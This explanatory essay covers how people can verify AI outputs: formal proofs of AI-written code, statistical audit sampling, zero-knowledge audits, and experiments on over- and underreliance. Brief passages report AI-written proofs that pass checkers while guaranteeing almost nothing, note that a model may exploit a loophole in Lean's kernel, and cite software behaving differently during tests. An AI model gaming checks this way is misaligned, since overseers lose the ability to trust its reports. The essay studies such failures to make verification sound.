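Most explanations that researchers have tested highlight the words or factors that weighed most in the system's decision, which does not let a reader check the answer. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlights may accurately show how the AI reached the wrong label, and they look convincing. By contrast, a highlighted sentence in a trusted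 encyclopaedia can settle where Einstein was born.

Fok and Weld also compiled 29 results from earlier experiments, looking for cases where a person and an AI system together did better than either one alone. This happened in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification. It happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score had also worked without any explanation. But Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already public, so someone who hadn't seen the results might have sorted a few of them differently.

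A person can use some explanations to confirm an answer but not to refute it. If the path drawn through a maze crosses a wall, that path is no use, but a legal one may still exist. Checking a comparison takes evidence about every option. To confirm which of three exits is nearest, a person needs the shortest path to each. Likewise, a person can't confirm that one region's return rate is the highest from a label on that region alone.

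The cost of checking also affects what counts as sensible reliance. If the manager skips the €120 reconstruction and the figure is wrong, she has overrelied by the usual definition, because she accepted a wrong answer. Fok and Weld call this *outcome-graded* reliance. They prefer a *strategy-graded* version, which depends on whether the person could expect the AI to do better than they would. They imagine two identical loan applications on which the AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so under outcome grading, following the advice was right for the first loan and wrong for the second. Strategy grading seems the fairer way to judge a person, though a company still needs to count the wrong answers its staff accepted.

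### How much each check leaves to belief

Checks differ in cost and in how much they ask the reader to take for granted.

| Check | What the reader still has to believe |
|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement says what somebody meant, and the proof checker works |
| Recomputation | The input data and the definition are right |
| Comparison with a source | The source is right, and the reader has understood it |
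| Second opinion | The other person or system is competent and would not make the same mistake |

Suppose two assistants are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.25% of questions. If half of each assistant's errors come from a faulty table they share, both will be wrong on about 2.6%, ten times as often.

The ranking orders checks by how much reason they give to believe an answer, but a check near the bottom may still be the right choice. Some answers can't be proved, such as a prediction that a coat will sell. An experienced colleague may also notice that the manager has asked for the wrong figure, which recomputing the answer would not catch.

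### What a formal proof leaves open

A formal proof is an argument written in a language exact enough for software to check every step against the rules of logic. The software's small core, or *kernel*, accepts or rejects a proof in the same way whoever wrote it, so the reader doesn't need to trust the author.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The work started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program strange inputs to try to make it crash. Fuzz tests can try only some inputs, while Claude's proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes. The kernel of a proof checker called Rocq checked the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*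 (2026), they establish that 239 test programs will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

A user of one of these libraries doesn't have to trust Claude, or Anthropic's account of how Claude worked. But someone does have to read the statement that was proved. It covers single-threaded programs for RISC-V, a type of processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. Most laptops and phones have other processors and so run different machine code. The statement is about crashes, so an image library that turned every photograph into a blank square could also satisfy it. Claude patched some of the bugs it found, and in those cases the proof covers only the patched code.

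Much more can go wrong when one model writes both the program and the statement to prove. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in checker. They used Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 short programming tasks, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% included no guarantee about the result, and only 1.9% included one that referred to anything in the separate specification. For most of the accepted programs, Dafny had confirmed little more than that the program was well formed and would finish.

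Vempaty and colleagues point out that a proof can be meaningful without a reference to the specification, because a programmer can write a meaningful guarantee without one. A proof that includes the reference can still be empty if the specification requires too little. For example, if the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only a result of zero or more, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 will pass. In the researchers' system, every program had to refer to its specification, yet 11.5% of the accepted programs in one set of tasks and 14.8% in another failed hidden tests.

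The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was a better case, because the statement did not come from the prover. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made the proof with Claude and released it as about 17 million lines in the proof language Lean, with no paper for people to read. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the Lean community confirmed the next day that the code proves the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Their checks correspond to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier:

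1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the stated theorem?
4. Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Software can do most of the work on the last three. The first needs a person who knows the subject, but they only have to read a short statement and its definitions instead of 17 million lines.

In the Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard warns against treating AI-written Lean code as evidence before anyone has run such tests. Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness, and a model may exploit a loophole if it finds one. He also mentions OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is consistent with Lean code reducing errors, but if retractions were unrelated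 to Lean code, all three would still be papers without it about one time in six.

In large software projects, even the part that people have to read can be long. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that readers have to trust. The specifications and rules are about 1/250 the length of the proof but are still as long as a thick book.

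kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tested where the protection ends. The author set a Claude agent to attack lean-zip, a compression program with Lean proofs, after removing the proofs so that the agent wouldn't know about them. More than 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the program's own code. They did find one in Lean's runtime, which every such proof takes for granted, and a crash in the part that reads archive headers, which nobody had verified. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing a file under one gigabyte returns the original. On its own, that would also be true of a program that never made any file smaller.

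### Drawing a random sample

An auditor has to check many answers to find out how often the assistant is wrong. But a retailer whose staff ask 1,000 questions a day has about 90,000 answers a quarter, far too many to recompute. The auditor can instead check a random sample to estimate an upper limit on the error rate.

1. Set the standard before looking at any answers, for example "fewer than 5% of answers about past orders are wrong."
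2. Define an error. The retailer might count a figure as wrong if it differs from the recomputed figure after rounding, or if it answers a different question from the one the user asked. The definition should also cover refusals and missing records.
3. List every answer from the period and let a random number generator pick the sample.
4. Trace each answer to its record and recompute it. Where the answer cites a document, open the source and see whether it supports the statement. Have two people grade the answers without conferring.
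5. Report the number of errors and the *upper bound*, the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the sample.

If a share *p* of all answers is wrong, the chance that *n* random answers contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 5% and 59 answers, that chance is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. An auditor who finds no errors in 59 answers can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. To report a rate below 1% with the same confidence, the auditor needs 299 answers without an error.

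If the auditor finds *k* errors, the upper bound is the value of *p* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, with *i* running from 0 to *k*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* answers from *n*. At that rate, a sample with so few errors would turn up only one time in twenty.

| Answers checked | Errors | Upper bound (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
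| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 2 | 6.2% |
| 100 | 5 | 10.2% |

Two errors in a sample of 100 don't support a claim that the error rate is below 5%, because the upper bound on the error rate is 6.2%. The auditor may also miss errors. If checks catch only nine in ten, the bound rises to about 6.8%.

A small sample that allows no errors will often fail a good system. An assistant that is wrong 2% of the time meets the 5% standard, but has only a 30% chance of giving 59 answers without an error. A sample of 124 that allows up to two errors supports the same claim and gives that assistant a 55% chance of passing. The auditor has to choose the plan in advance. Suppose an auditor starts with 59 answers, passes the system if there are no errors, and extends the sample to 93 if there is one, passing the system if no more are found. A system with a true error rate of 5% will then pass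 about 7.5% of the time, instead of less than 5%.

A simple random sample also spends most of its effort on answers that hardly matter. Suppose 9,000 of the quarter's answers went into board papers or contracts, and the other 81,000 were everyday questions. The auditor could check 100 from each group. If 5 of the important answers and 2 of the everyday ones are wrong, the sample contains 7 errors in 200, or 3.5%, but that overstates the overall rate because it gives both groups equal weight. The overall estimate is

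(9,000 × 5% + 81,000 × 2%) ÷ 90,000 = 2.3%.

The audit report should also give the results for each group separately, because the director who signs the contracts needs the 10.2% bound for important answers. The retailer might treat questions about returns as another group. These questions make up about one in twenty, so a random sample of 59 would contain only about three of them, too few to expose a fault that affects only returns.

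### When the provider picks the sample

All of this arithmetic assumes that the answers were picked at random. If a provider with 15% wrong answers hands over 299 that it knows to be right, the auditor will find no errors and still calculate an upper bound of 1% on the error rate, and nothing in the sample would reveal the problem.

A provider can skew the sample without being dishonest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and 80 of those came from runs that crashed and left incomplete records. If the provider removes those 80 records before the auditor draws the sample, 20 errors remain among 920 answers, and the error rate falls from 10% to 2.2%. Providers can get a similar effect by suggesting that the auditor sample from a quiet month, or by learning which answers the auditor has picked in time to correct them.

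The auditor can prevent much of this by fixing the list of answers before drawing the random numbers. If the provider has given an outsider a fingerprint of its log, it can't change the list unnoticed once it knows the sample. A missing record should count as an error, or at least appear in the audit report.

An auditor who samples only from the log cannot find answers that were never logged. To find those, the auditor has to start from another source, perhaps by taking 20 figures from old board papers and looking for each one in the log. The auditor could also compare the number of logged answers with the number of requests on the vendor's invoice.

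### Independence and access

Companies can audit their own systems, and an internal team usually knows which parts to check. But Verma and colleagues report that outsiders find internal audits less credible, partly because companies carry them out in different ways and seldom publish the results. External auditors don't report to the people who built the system, but if they start only after launch, a fault may harm people before anyone corrects it.

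An external audit is still hard to trust if the company chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers instead assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. This is good evidence that an auditor's terms of employment affect what the auditor reports. However, the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, and AI answers are harder to grade than pollution is to measure.

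Independent organisations called *notified bodies* carry out some of the assessments the EU requires for high-risk AI systems. But providers of applicant-scoring software can generally assess their own compliance, so an employer who wants an outside opinion has to ask for one.

An independent auditor can't do much without access. To audit answers, the auditor needs all of them, the record of each run and the data as it stood at the time. Asking the live system new questions and interviewing the people who run it also help. The right to publish matters too, because a provider that can suppress a bad audit can commission several and release the best one.

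### Confidential evidence and zero-knowledge proofs

Providers often refuse auditors access to evidence because it contains trade secrets or personal data. The usual solution is to have the auditor sign a confidentiality agreement, or read the files on the provider's premises without copying them, but the public then has to rely on the auditor's word.

A *zero-knowledge proof* can remove some of that need for belief. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a seller may want to convince a colour-blind buyer that two balls differ in colour without telling the buyer which one is red. The buyer hides both balls, chooses whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. A seller who can see a difference will always answer correctly, while one who is bluffing has to guess and will get ten rounds right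 only about once in 1,000 attempts.

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, apply the idea to audits of AI systems. The provider proves that it has a secret *w* for which

C(*x*, *w*) = *y*.

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the output, *w* might be the numbers that make up the model, and C is the calculation. If the proof also ties *w* to a fingerprint of the approved model, the auditor learns that the approved model produced *y* from *x*, but doesn't see the model. A bank could use such a proof to show that it scored a loan application with the model its regulator had approved.

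The proof covers only the calculation, so the auditor still has to judge whether the approved model is good and whether the input was true. Scaramuzza and colleagues say the proofs are evidence for an auditor's decision and do not replace it. They mention the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars' software detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them. A proof that the same software ran in the laboratory and on the road would not have exposed this, because the same software did run in both places. Auditors can guard against such behaviour by sampling answers from ordinary use.

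Another limit is the computation that proofs require. The researchers' tests used models for tables of data and MobileNet-v2, an image model much smaller than a modern language model. They conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs suit audits on demand, where someone asks about particular outputs. For a constant stream of answers, they describe a method that needs less computation, in which the provider commits to every answer but produces proofs only for a random sample. If a provider secretly sends 5% of requests to a cheaper model, a random sample of 59 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one of those.

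### Audits as ritual

Michael Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) argues that an audit can provide comfort whether or not the auditors learn anything. When an activity is hard to check directly, auditors tend to check the organisation's own controls instead, and organisations learn to produce whatever auditors can easily examine. Verma and colleagues quote Brian Pentland, who wrote that auditing turns untrustworthy practices "into a form that auditors and the public can be comfortable with". They cite this comfort as a benefit, while Power sees it as part of the problem.

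An auditor of the retailer's assistant might well confirm that a glossary exists, that the log is intact and that somebody approved every change to the prompt, without recomputing any return rates. The assistant could then pass the audit even if it answered 30% of returns questions incorrectly.

One reply to Power's objection is that auditors can check the answers themselves by recomputing a random sample. The objection still has some force, because the people who define an error may come to prefer errors that are easy to grade. They might count wrong totals and ignore answers to the wrong question. The Gujarat experiment is a stronger reply. The pollution audits there had become close to a ritual, and changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors made the audits informative again.

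Even an audit that finds nothing may be useful, because companies that expect one keep records they might otherwise delete. But this is a reason to require records, and it doesn't justify much confidence in the auditor's conclusion.

The retailer can also test the audit. Someone outside the audit team could add 20 unmarked answers with known errors to the sample before the auditor reviews it. If the auditor finds 18 of them, the assumption that the audit catches nine in ten errors looks reasonable. If the auditor finds only 8, a clean report on the other answers is weak evidence that they are correct.

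## Testing whether transparency improves reliance

Suppose the retailer adds calculation labels and source links to the assistant's answers, then surveys its staff and finds that average trust in the assistant has risen from 6 to 7 out of 10. The survey can't show whether staff now catch more wrong figures, so it isn't enough to call the change a success.

### Why a trust questionnaire is the wrong measure

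A rise in trust is good if staff were rejecting sound answers, and bad if they were already accepting too many faulty ones. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) found both problems among doctors. Each doctor diagnosed 30 invented patients. For each one, they chose a diagnosis, saw one from a simulated AI system, and could change their answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

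The results cover cases in which the doctor and the system initially disagreed. When trust was high, doctors switched to 26% of the system's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when trust was higher. So a company can't simply aim for the highest or lowest score on a trust questionnaire.

Trust scores can still be useful as a warning of inappropriate reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason had the system give reasons for its answer when a user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. In experiments with doctors and laypeople, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forced pauses reduced overreliance but not underreliance. However, the method needs a trust rating after every decision, which few workplaces would accept, and attempts to infer trust from users' behaviour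 instead were not accurate enough.

People's stated trust can also differ from their habits. The software engineers surveyed in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model* (2026) said they were cautious about adopting a model's output without review. Many of them, particularly those early or midway in their careers, still often turned to a model before documentation or colleagues. Turning to a model first isn't overreliance if they then review the output, but the survey can't show whether they do.

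Explanations may not raise trust by much. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, mostly of systems other than generative AI, and found a correlation of about 0.20. This means differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust (0.20 squared). The results also varied widely between studies, and chance explains only about a fifth of that variation, so the average is a poor guide to any one product. The correlation also doesn't show whether the systems deserved the extra trust.

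### Two error rates

A better test compares what people accept with what is right. It needs two rates:

- **overreliance** = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers;
- **underreliance** = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers.

Suppose staff see 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Without sources, they accept 72 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. With sources, they accept 70 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones.

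| | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% | 9 ÷ 20 = 45% |
| Underreliance | 8 ÷ 80 = 10% | 10 ÷ 80 = 12.5% |
| Answers accepted | 88 | 79 |
| Right answers accepted and wrong ones rejected | 72 + 4 = 76 | 70 + 11 = 81 |

The sources made staff slightly more likely to reject right answers and much less likely to accept wrong ones. A vendor that counted only accepted answers would see the count fall from 88 to 79 and might remove the sources. A vendor that measured only overreliance could make the opposite mistake, because a warning that scared staff into rejecting every answer would reduce overreliance to zero.

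Whether showing sources is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose the two rates stay the same but the assistant is right 98% of the time. In 1,000 answers, 20 are wrong, and the sources prevent staff from accepting seven of them. But staff also reject about 24 more of the 980 right answers, so they make fewer good decisions overall than they did without sources. The retailer should still want the sources if accepting a wrong figure is more than about three and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

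### Measures that need a first answer

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Ten used overreliance and underreliance in roughly this form, which the review calls the traditional view. Its weakness is that it gives people credit for accepting a right answer they would have reached anyway. Most experiments therefore ask people to answer alone, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise their own. That allows two further measures:

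- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Both should be as close to 100% as possible.

An experiment with 46 dermatology doctors shows how much the choice of measure matters. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave each doctor 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering alone, the doctor saw an answer from CORA, an assistant that searches medical texts and cites passages from them. The doctor then judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts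 make it possible to sort all 736 decisions:

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance was 110 ÷ 171, or 64%, and relative self-reliance was 31 ÷ 48, or 65%. So when CORA contradicted a doctor who was right, the doctor switched to a wrong answer about a third of the time. Overreliance looks much worse, at 66%, because CORA was wrong in 92 decisions and the doctor's final answer was wrong in 61 of them. (This counts any wrong final answer as overreliance, as Raees and Papangelis do.) Most of the difference comes from the 44 decisions in which the doctor was already wrong before seeing CORA's answer. CORA did not cause those errors, but nothing it displayed led the doctors to correct them.

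Raees and Papangelis also describe a *dominance view*, which two of the 22 studies used. It names all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, so it covers the six decisions in which a doctor abandoned a right answer that matched CORA's. The names can be confusing, since someone who was wrong and rightly switched to the AI's answer shows "beneficial over-reliance".

Eight studies measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often they switched to its answer. Neither measure depends on whether the AI's answer was right. The most common measure, final accuracy, does depend on this, but it can rise while people become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

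The retailer could use the first-answer measures with analysts, who can work out a return rate themselves. These measures suit the manager less well, because she asks the assistant when she doesn't know the answer. Making her guess first might also change how carefully she reads the assistant's answer. Overreliance and underreliance are more practical measures for her.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

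Chanda and colleagues then split the decisions by whether the doctor had judged at least one citation to support CORA's answer.

| | No supporting citation | At least one |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's answer when it was right | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When citations looked supportive, doctors corrected more mistakes but also abandoned more right answers. This happened even though the experiment made them rate every passage before revising anything, so getting people to open the source is not enough. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and the doctors often failed to notice when this was the case.

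The evidence for harm is thin because it rests on only 23 decisions. The researchers also did not assign the supportive citations at random. A doctor who already doubted their own answer may have judged the passages more generously, and that doubt would then explain both the rating and the switch. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer without citations, and no group that only got a second chance to think. Measuring the effect of citations requires an experiment that gives them to some people and withholds them from others.

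### Two experiments on citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one per answer or five per answer. For some participants in the citation groups, the links came from other participants' questions and were unrelated to the answer.

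Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In a regression that controlled for age, education and other characteristics, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and making them random lowered it by 0.27. Trust was therefore about 0.12 points higher with random citations than with none. The paper presents this as an increase in trust, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that irrelevant citations did not noticeably reduce trust compared with no citations.

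One reason may be that participants rarely checked the citations. They checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and moving the mouse over a link to see its address was enough to count as a check. Participants who had checked a random citation did not rate the chatbot's later answers any lower.

Answers that people checked also got lower trust ratings. This correlation doesn't show that checking reduces trust, because people who already distrust an answer have more reason to check it. Ding and colleagues expected this, based on Baier's idea of trust as not monitoring. The experiment also didn't measure whether reliance was good or bad, because nobody recorded which answers were right.

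In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from an imaginary AI system that was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

| The answer came with | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
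| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by almost 5. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and cut agreement with wrong ones by 10. The 6-point rise alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects probably is not (p = 0.002).

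Self-contradictory explanations did help people reject wrong answers. One wrong answer included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanations contained such contradictions, compared with 83% when the explanations were consistent.

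Here too, most people (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. This difference may arise because more careful people are more likely to click.

The two experiments are compatible. In Kim and colleagues' study, sources also raised participants' rating of how well a wrong answer was justified, from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, while the share who agreed with it fell from 78% to 68%. People can be more impressed by cited answers in general and still reject more of the wrong ones. A trust questionnaire like the one Ding and colleagues used would measure only how impressed people were.

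Sources probably helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment because they were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so someone who opened a source cited for a wrong answer could often find the right answer there. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study read passages that could appear to support the mistake. Many citations in real products are relevant to the subject but don't support the statement they are attached to, so a buyer shouldn't assume that Kim and colleagues' result will apply to those products.

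The result also depends on an AI system that was wrong half the time. Sources alone did best in the experiment, with about 53% of answers correct, largely because there were so many wrong answers to reject. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would answer correctly 69% of the time with sources alone, 72% with explanations alone and 74% with both. But they might well behave differently with a better system, and nobody has run the experiment with one.

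### The cost of checking

Older research had already given reasons to doubt that more information leads to better decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments in which 3,800 people saw predictions from models that worked identically, but only some people could see inside the model. Those who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following it when they should. Transparency also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

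Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people overrely on AI when checking its answer takes more effort than it seems to be worth. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits and an AI system that picked the right exit 80% of the time. Some people saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, while others read it as written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which contain the same information but take far more work to check. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to check, and how much money was at stake.

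This helps to explain the results of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, since showing a model's workings gives people more to read without necessarily helping them find mistakes faster. It also suggests that making it harder to accept an answer without thinking could work, for example by making people wait before they see the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which this approach reduced reliance on wrong answers but also on right ones. People did best in the versions they liked and trusted least, so a company that used a questionnaire to choose between those versions would have picked a worse one.

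Most people seem unwilling to take the trouble to check citations in current chatbots. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that users hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of references on every platform tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. User satisfaction stayed high even for systems with less accurate references.

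### Calculation steps and a red warning

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing calculation labels. It presents a chatbot that analyses which pages visitors to an online shop open. When a user hovers over a figure, a panel shows the filters and results behind it in plain words. If the chatbot reports that 31.3% of South African mobile visitors abandoned their carts, the panel shows that 67.3% put something in a cart, 36% went to the checkout, and the chatbot subtracted the second figure from the first.

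Ninety people whose jobs involved data analysis rated ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the claims were wrong. One gave email's share of traffic among visitors aged 45 to 70, but the calculation left out the age filter and covered all visitors. A third of the participants saw the calculation steps, a third saw computer code and a third saw only the claims.

| Average rating | Claims only | Code | Calculation steps |
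|---|---|---|---|
| Right claims | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |
| Reliability of the chatbot overall | 1.37 | 1.80 | 0.77 |

People who saw the steps were far better than the others at telling the chatbot's correct claims from its wrong ones. They also gave the chatbot the lowest reliability score, which was sensible because it got four claims in ten wrong. Someone who picked a design by its reliability score would have chosen the code, which left people undecided about the wrong claims.

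A separate experiment, also with 90 people, used only correct claims. The code and the steps both raised ratings, with no clear difference between them. Because none of the claims were wrong, the higher ratings could mean either that people judged the claims better or that they were just more generous.

An ordinary label would probably not do as well on wrong claims. The software marked each wrong claim in red, along with the place where it conflicted with the data, so participants mostly had to believe a warning. If software can find errors this reliably, it should correct them before anyone sees the answer. The retailer still needs to know whether people notice a missing filter when nothing is marked in red. Law and colleagues, some of whom work for the company Adaptive Machines, also point out that they measured opinions about claims, not decisions.

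### A test the retailer could run

None of these experiments can show whether the retailer's labels work for its own staff. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies used people without relevant expertise, and that most measured single encounters with a system. The retailer, by contrast, can test its labels with real users asking real questions over several weeks.

1. **Choose the decision and the rule.** The test might ask whether managers put a figure into a report. Before it starts, the retailer writes down how much improvement would justify keeping the labels.
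2. **Plant errors.** Analysts prepare wrong answers of the kinds the assistant has really given, such as a return rate that includes exchanges. Half should have a label or source that exposes the mistake. The other half should have one that is on the subject but doesn't settle the matter, since those may give false comfort. Analysts also confirm a sample of right answers, because underreliance can't be measured without them.
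3. **Keep a control group.** Chance decides which managers get labels. The others see the same right and wrong answers without them.
4. **Use real stakes.** Managers ask about their own work. When one accepts a planted error, the software records the decision, then reveals the error and supplies the right figure before the report goes anywhere.
5. **Log the checks.** The software records hovering, clicking, time spent and requests for an analyst's help.
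6. **Measure twice.** The retailer compares the groups in the first two weeks and again in weeks seven and eight, when the labels are no longer new.

Staff should know in advance that some answers will be wrong, and agree to take part. The warning will make both groups more watchful than usual, so everyday overreliance is probably higher than the test suggests. The comparison between the groups should be less affected.

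The logs help to explain the result. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people did three tasks with a model that sometimes gave them plausible misinformation. The people who overrelied most tended to copy whole paragraphs, skip reading the task properly and accept false statements even after hesitating, none of which shows in the finished work. At the retailer, if overreliance falls but hardly anyone opens the full label, the short line under the figure may account for the whole reduction, and the rest of the label could be removed.

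The test needs more people than a quick trial would include. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 80% to 60%, the retailer needs about 80 independent decisions on wrong answers in each group. Decisions by the same manager are not independent, because some managers check everything and others check nothing. If each manager meets four planted errors in a period, and one manager's decisions have a correlation of 0.3, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3, or 1.9, to about 152 decisions, or 38 managers, in each group. A smaller company could run the test for longer or look only for a larger effect.

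To decide whether to keep the labels, the retailer should add up the losses from wrong figures that managers accepted, the time they wasted on right figures that they rejected, and the time they spent reading labels. If the total is clearly lower with labels in the last two weeks, the retailer should keep them, even if trust has fallen. If trust has risen but the total is no lower, it should remove them from the managers' screens, however popular they are. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors accepted more wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, so a feature that only raises trust could make later decisions worse.

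The team should not count an unclear result as a success. Suppose trust rises from 6 to 7, and overreliance is 78% without labels and 75% with them. With 40 managers in each group, the true effect on overreliance could be anywhere from a fall of about 16 points to a rise of about 10. The team could shorten the label, or move its most useful line next to the figure, and test it again. In the meantime, the software should keep storing the full label with each answer's record for analysts and auditors to use.
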